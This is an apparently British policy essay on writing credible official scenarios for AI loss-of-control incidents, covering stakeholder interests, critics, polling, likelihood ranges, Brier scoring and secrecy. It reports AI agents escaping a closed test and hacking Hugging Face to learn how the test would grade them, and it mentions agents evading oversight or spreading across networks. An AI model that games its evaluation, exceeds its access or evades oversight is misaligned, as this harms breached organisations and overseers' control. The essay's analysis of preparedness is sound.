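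There is still little evidence for such speed. The July intrusion took days, and ordinary malicious software can also spread within hours. According to a government paper reported by MLex, frontier AI has increased the speed and scale of cyber attacks, so people planning for human attackers face much of the same problem. In both cases, planners need to settle decisions in advance. A hospital's computer manager should be able to disconnect a suspicious system without asking a minister, and should know that nobody will punish them for a sensible false alarm.

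Openly downloadable models are harder to fit into a common plan. A company can stop every copy of a model that runs only on its own computers, but once people have downloaded a model, neither the developer nor a minister with emergency powers can recall it. The Government Office for Science notes that open systems are also harder to monitor and that users can easily remove their safeguards. A stolen model would cause the same problem. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends stronger protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

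Open models also have advantages in an emergency. Outsiders can examine them more thoroughly, and defenders can run them when a commercial service is unavailable or blocks their requests. Banning a dangerous model might take a tool away from the people investigating it, so an emergency power to restrict access should allow exceptions for them.

The best arrangement is probably a common plan for the consequences, whatever caused them, with a short supplement for AI. The supplement would list the developers and hosting companies to call, the evidence to preserve, the signs that copies of the model are still running and the people who can order a shutdown. For downloaded models, the hosting companies are the most useful contacts, because large models need powerful computers, which many users rent. If the copies are on computers whose owners ignore British requests, responders will have to disconnect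 the affected services and look after the people who depend on them.

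## Keeping AI scenarios credible

A hospital manager who receives a plan for an AI incident may reasonably ask who wrote the scenario behind it, because most people who know enough to write such a scenario have a stake in how bad it looks.

### Who has a stake

Frontier AI companies know the most about what their systems can do, but they also sell those systems. According to critics cited in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to bring about regulation that would favour them as the largest firms. Axios disagrees. Its reporters talked over several months to dozens of employees, who see models that the public does not, and found them increasingly frightened. But Axios concedes that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

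A company's actions are better evidence than its employees' interviews. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents hacked Hugging Face. A pause costs money, but this one followed a public embarrassment, so concern about safety may not have been the only motive.

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyber attacks (beSpacific, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some of these companies sell both AI and protection against attacks, which gives them a commercial interest in the warning, but they may still be right. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no such interest, gave a similar warning in November, but with a timeframe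 of two years.

The British government both promotes AI and is responsible for managing its risks. At the Labour Party conference in September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that people should take warnings from AI companies' staff seriously. Ahmed (2026) reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* that Narayan was more worried about cyber attacks than human extinction, and that he also talked about AI's benefits, including new jobs. This position is reasonable, but it gives a minister a reason to prefer a scenario that justifies stronger defences without frightening investors. Since July the Cabinet Office has run AI strategy, the AI Security Institute and the NSRA, so one department promotes AI, tests it and compares its risks with all other national risks.

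Evaluators would have little work without dangerous capabilities to measure. *Superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, bases its case for a ban on the risk of extinction, so an official scenario with 30 deaths would give it little support. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) assesses companies on whether their leaders regularly talk about extreme risks, which gives those leaders another reason to do so. Sceptics also have reputations to protect, especially if they are known for saying the danger is exaggerated.

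### Companies rehearse the aftermath

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, Axios, 9 October 2026) reported that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately rehearsing the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They thought it would most likely be a cyber attack that cut people off from banking, the internet or even power and water. Their planners assumed that Democrats in Congress would then try to shut AI down quickly, but expected this to be difficult because the economy depends heavily on AI investment and anyone can already download capable models. The companies are preparing mainly by educating members of Congress, with the aim of influencing the laws that follow.

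OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Curi reports that many leading researchers and executives think a major incident is inevitable, and that many insiders expect one within six to twelve months. OpenAI's reply may well be accurate, because a company can rehearse for an event without adopting its employees' forecasts.

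It makes sense for these companies to prepare for a crisis, but the exercises Curi describes are about who will get the blame and which laws will follow. A hospital needs to know how long its logins will be down. Officials who borrow a developer's scenario should look closely at the cause it assumes, because the cause affects which new rules seem the obvious response. If a criminal misuses a downloaded model, that response is stricter rules for open models, which compete with the developer's own, but if the developer's agents escape from a test, it is stricter rules for the developer.

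### Do official worst cases exaggerate the danger?

Giving a guess an official government score makes it look like a finding. An AI scenario with little evidence behind it would appear on the same chart as coastal flooding, and ministers could cite it to justify powers they wanted anyway. Planning for an imaginary AI escape also takes officials' time away from harms AI is already causing, such as fraud. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, calls AI's problems "widespread and multiplying" and says that none of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all". When the Office for National Statistics (2026) asked adults in June about the negative effects of AI, 81% named the difficulty of telling whether news is fake, 77% named the use of personal data without consent, and 63% named a greater chance of cybercrime.

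The best-known theoretical basis for this complaint is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming like a separate species. They warned that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turned out to be a normal technology (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They wanted governments to concentrate on resilience instead.

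Kapoor and Narayanan updated their view after the incidents of summer 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they still reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and they want governments to identify specific dangers and build defences against each one. They consider cyber attacks urgent because agents can carry them out on their own, and they want more investment in controlling agents and clear legal liability for AI companies. They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, trusted companies too much to take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

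After these changes, their argument no longer applies to every official worst case. A scenario in which agents force a login provider to close is specific, and preparing for it would also help after an ordinary hack. The argument still applies to any scenario built by starting with "loss of control" and adding harm until it looks impressive. It is harder to tell whether such scenarios distract officials from present harms. Fake news and misuse of data are mostly gradual problems, so a register of emergencies would leave them out anyway. Cybercrime concerns both groups of critics. But officials' time is limited, and outsiders can't see how they divide it.

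### Or do they understate it?

The government's public analysis of chronic risks has four pages on AI and does not cover loss of control. Critics argue that omitting loss of control is also a judgement, and that many specialists reject it. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes no company can responsibly keep developing AI at full speed for much longer with today's methods of alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring. His colleague Dean Ball describes agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction above 10%, according to Ahmed.

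The complaint matters even if these people are wrong. If a minister hears of a 10% risk over ten years and divides it by 100 because the insiders may be biased, the result is 0.1% over ten years, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. That is still ten times the government's old threshold for considering an accident. Preparing too much wastes money, but a government that prepares too little for a loss of control may have no chance to correct its mistake. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

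The probabilities are the weakest part of the case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put it at 10 to 20%. Yet Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Dividing the estimates by 100 is no better founded, since a sceptic could divide by 10,000 and get a risk well below the threshold. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios also cites, current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

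The government could address much of both complaints by publishing a specific, limited scenario and stating that it leaves out a worse outcome whose likelihood experts dispute.

### How the head of MI5 worded his warning

Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke in his annual threat update on 16 October 2025 of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". In the passage, which the House of Lords Library reproduces, he said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and was, on the whole, an optimist about technology. He said AI might never "mean" harm, but he thought it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it.

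Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, later quoted the speech in a question for debate in the House of Lords. He kept the words "potential" and "may" but left out the remarks about Hollywood and optimism. McCallum's main qualifications survived because they were in the same phrase as the warning. In 2009 the Chief Medical Officer's caveat was separate from the figure of 65,000 deaths, so journalists could easily drop it. Officials writing an AI scenario could follow McCallum's example and put the likelihood in the same phrase as the event. "A 1-in-80 chance of a five-day shutdown" is harder to misquote than "a five-day shutdown" with a separate note on likelihood.

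McCallum gave no probability, date or level of harm. That was sensible for a speech about a danger he was only starting to study, but a hospital could not use the speech to decide how many paper forms to keep. It would also be almost impossible to show that he had been wrong.

### What the public already thinks

The British public is already worried about AI. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 75% of people were concerned that it could threaten humanity. Ipsos (2026) reported in September that 35% thought AI was having a positive impact on the world, while 49% disagreed. In April, 41% of the 2,000 people polled for King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026) said they were afraid of AI, although between a quarter and a third answered "don't know" to each question. People easily agree that something is a threat when a pollster names it as one, so these figures probably overstate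 how often they think about AI.

Worried readers won't necessarily believe an official scenario. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that about three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies, so people will be less inclined to believe a scenario that seems to come from those companies. The government also has a trust problem. In an older YouGov poll, 64% wanted it to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, compared with 87% for pandemics. But in a separate poll, 68% had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI.

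American opinion on AI risk has started to divide along political lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. The figures are now 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. President Trump has called talk of AI risks a hoax. If the same happens in Britain, people may judge a scenario by the party of the minister who announces it, much as they did with the Yellowhammer papers on Brexit.

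### Likelihoods and likely cases

A likelihood range beside each of the 2009 swine flu death toll scenarios would have shown readers how unlikely officials thought 65,000 deaths were. It would have helped less with the highest Covid-19 curve of 2020, which was already far too high and needed correcting before anyone gave it a probability.

For AI, the range of likelihoods may be too wide to help. In the invented example of a login provider, it ran from 0.1 to 14% at its widest, and journalists would be tempted to print the top figure. The likelihood must also refer to the same event as the harm. Amodei's 10 to 25% is for an undefined catastrophe, so it would be misleading next to a particular death toll. Officials would have to describe the event precisely and then ask specialists how likely it is, which could take months.

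Publishing a likely case beside the worst case would have given people in 2009 an official estimate that matched the mild disease they saw. In 2020 it would have taken very little extra work, because the modellers had already produced a lower estimate.

In the likely case, an AI intrusion would resemble the one at Hugging Face. Agents would read some internal data, staff would stop them within a week, and most customers would notice nothing. Using the invented middle figures from the login example, more than 95% of intrusions at a major provider would end without a shutdown. Some managers will read this and decide to do nothing. Officials could make that less likely by explaining that organisations should use the likely case to judge what to expect, and the worst case to decide how many days they must be able to work on paper.

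### Authors, interests and dissent

Outside authors with no health budget to protect would have been less likely to let NHS capacity determine the fatality rate in the influenza scenario. They might also have objected when officials removed volcanic ash from the assessment in 2009.

Having the AI Security Institute write the AI scenarios would not achieve this separation, because the institute belongs to the department that runs AI strategy. One of the summer's incidents also happened during the institute's own tests, so it would be writing partly about itself. Outside authors would need access to developers' confidential results, and it may be hard to find enough specialists who have never worked for a developer or a campaign group. Outside authors may also make the scenarios too severe, because they don't pay for the preparations, so a minister should still choose the final severity.

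Officials also need to bring together outsiders from AI safety and cyber security, because the two groups can interpret the same incidents differently. Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI safety researchers mostly saw the 2026 incidents as a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to reason covertly, while cyber security specialists mostly saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. A panel of safety researchers might write a scenario in which agents hide for weeks, while security specialists might assume that the developer fixes the security flaw in a day.

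Declaring interests would help readers judge how independent the evidence is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, discloses that the Future of Life Institute funded it. The institute also supported the survey of 111 American national security specialists. A reader who knows this won't treat the two as wholly independent sources. The declarations would take up about a page, but there is little evidence that they would have prevented a past failure. As far as anyone knows, the British mistakes over influenza, volcanic ash and Covid-19 had other causes. Readers also can't tell from a declaration which way to adjust an estimate. An employee with shares in an AI company might gain from a scenario that makes the company's product look powerful, or lose from the regulation that follows.

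The case for recording dissent is stronger. If officials had printed their advisers' doubts beside the old scenario's figure of 200 deaths from a new infectious disease, planners would have had a reason to ask what would happen if contact tracing failed.

The Federation of American Scientists describes three views of AI: it is overhyped, it is a powerful but normal technology, or it may lead to systems humans can't control. It suggests asking what evidence would support or challenge a claimed risk, and whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time to change policy. Authors who disagree with an AI scenario could answer both questions in a paragraph and give their own estimate. For example, a sceptic might predict that no agent will cause an outage longer than a day before July 2027. The record should also show how many authors agreed, because a minister who wants to do nothing could quote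 that sceptic and ignore everybody else.

### Expiry dates and scoring

The government did not replace its 2011 influenza strategy until March 2026, six years after Covid-19 reached Britain. If the strategy had carried an expiry date, officials would have had to reconsider it sooner. AI scenarios go out of date much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor revised important parts of their view in seventeen months. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate said experts agreed that AI systems were not then capable of undermining human control. Six months later, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test and hacked another company. Experts may still think that no system could escape control permanently, but a planner needs to know that the briefing came before the incident.

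Frequent renewal takes staff time, and a busy owner may renew a scenario without rereading it. An owner could also drop an awkward scenario by missing the renewal deadline. Expired scenarios should therefore stay on the public list, marked as expired, until an official gives a reason for removing them.

Nobody can usefully score one scenario with a 1% chance, because it probably won't happen whether the estimate is good or bad. Officials can score predictions about warning signs instead. A common method is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

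$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of signs, $p_i$ is the probability a forecaster gave to sign $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the sign appeared and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one sign is that a developer reports another unintended intrusion by its agents before July 2027. If one does, an author who said 90% scores 0.01 and a critic who said 40% scores 0.36. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

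It takes many forecasts to show reliably who forecasts well. If 20 independent signs each have a 70% chance of appearing, a forecaster who correctly gives each one 70% still has about an 11% chance of scoring worse than a forecaster who gives each one 50%, and another 11% chance of tying. Scores also depend on how thoroughly developers search their records. Someone who is good at predicting intrusions may be bad at predicting how long a hospital will be without its computers.

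Checking for warning signs would still have helped in October 2020, when infections in England rose far above the official worst case. A rule requiring planners to review the scenario whenever infections passed its limit would have alerted them that the scenario was too mild.

The same approach could make the argument over AI more productive. The insiders who told Curi to expect a major event within a year could define "major" and give a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan think recent incidents support their view that progress is continuous, because rogue agents attracted attention while they were still far from causing serious harm. A disaster that was not preceded by smaller accidents of the same kind would count against that view.

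### What to keep secret

Hospitals can prepare for losing a login provider without knowing which provider is vulnerable. Officials could therefore publish the scenario's effects, duration and likelihood, but withhold the provider's name and the weakness that attackers or agents might use. They should also keep secret the exact level of activity that sets off an alarm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test would grade them, so agents might also look up the alarm level if it were published.

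British planners have suffered more from secrecy than from openness, as when officials deleted volcanic ash as a risk and when businesses never saw the staff absence figure. Making all AI scenarios secret would repeat these mistakes. Officials should instead give a reason and a review date for each detail they withhold, and they should never hide that they have deleted a risk. They could start with the AI risk register, which ministers have described only in general terms.

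Outside experts can't correct details they are not allowed to see. The government could give a few of them security clearance to check the secret parts. This would cost little, but everyone else would have to rely on their judgement. The government can publish the planning assumptions for hospitals much more freely, because an attacker learns almost nothing useful from reading that hospitals should plan for five days of using paper records.
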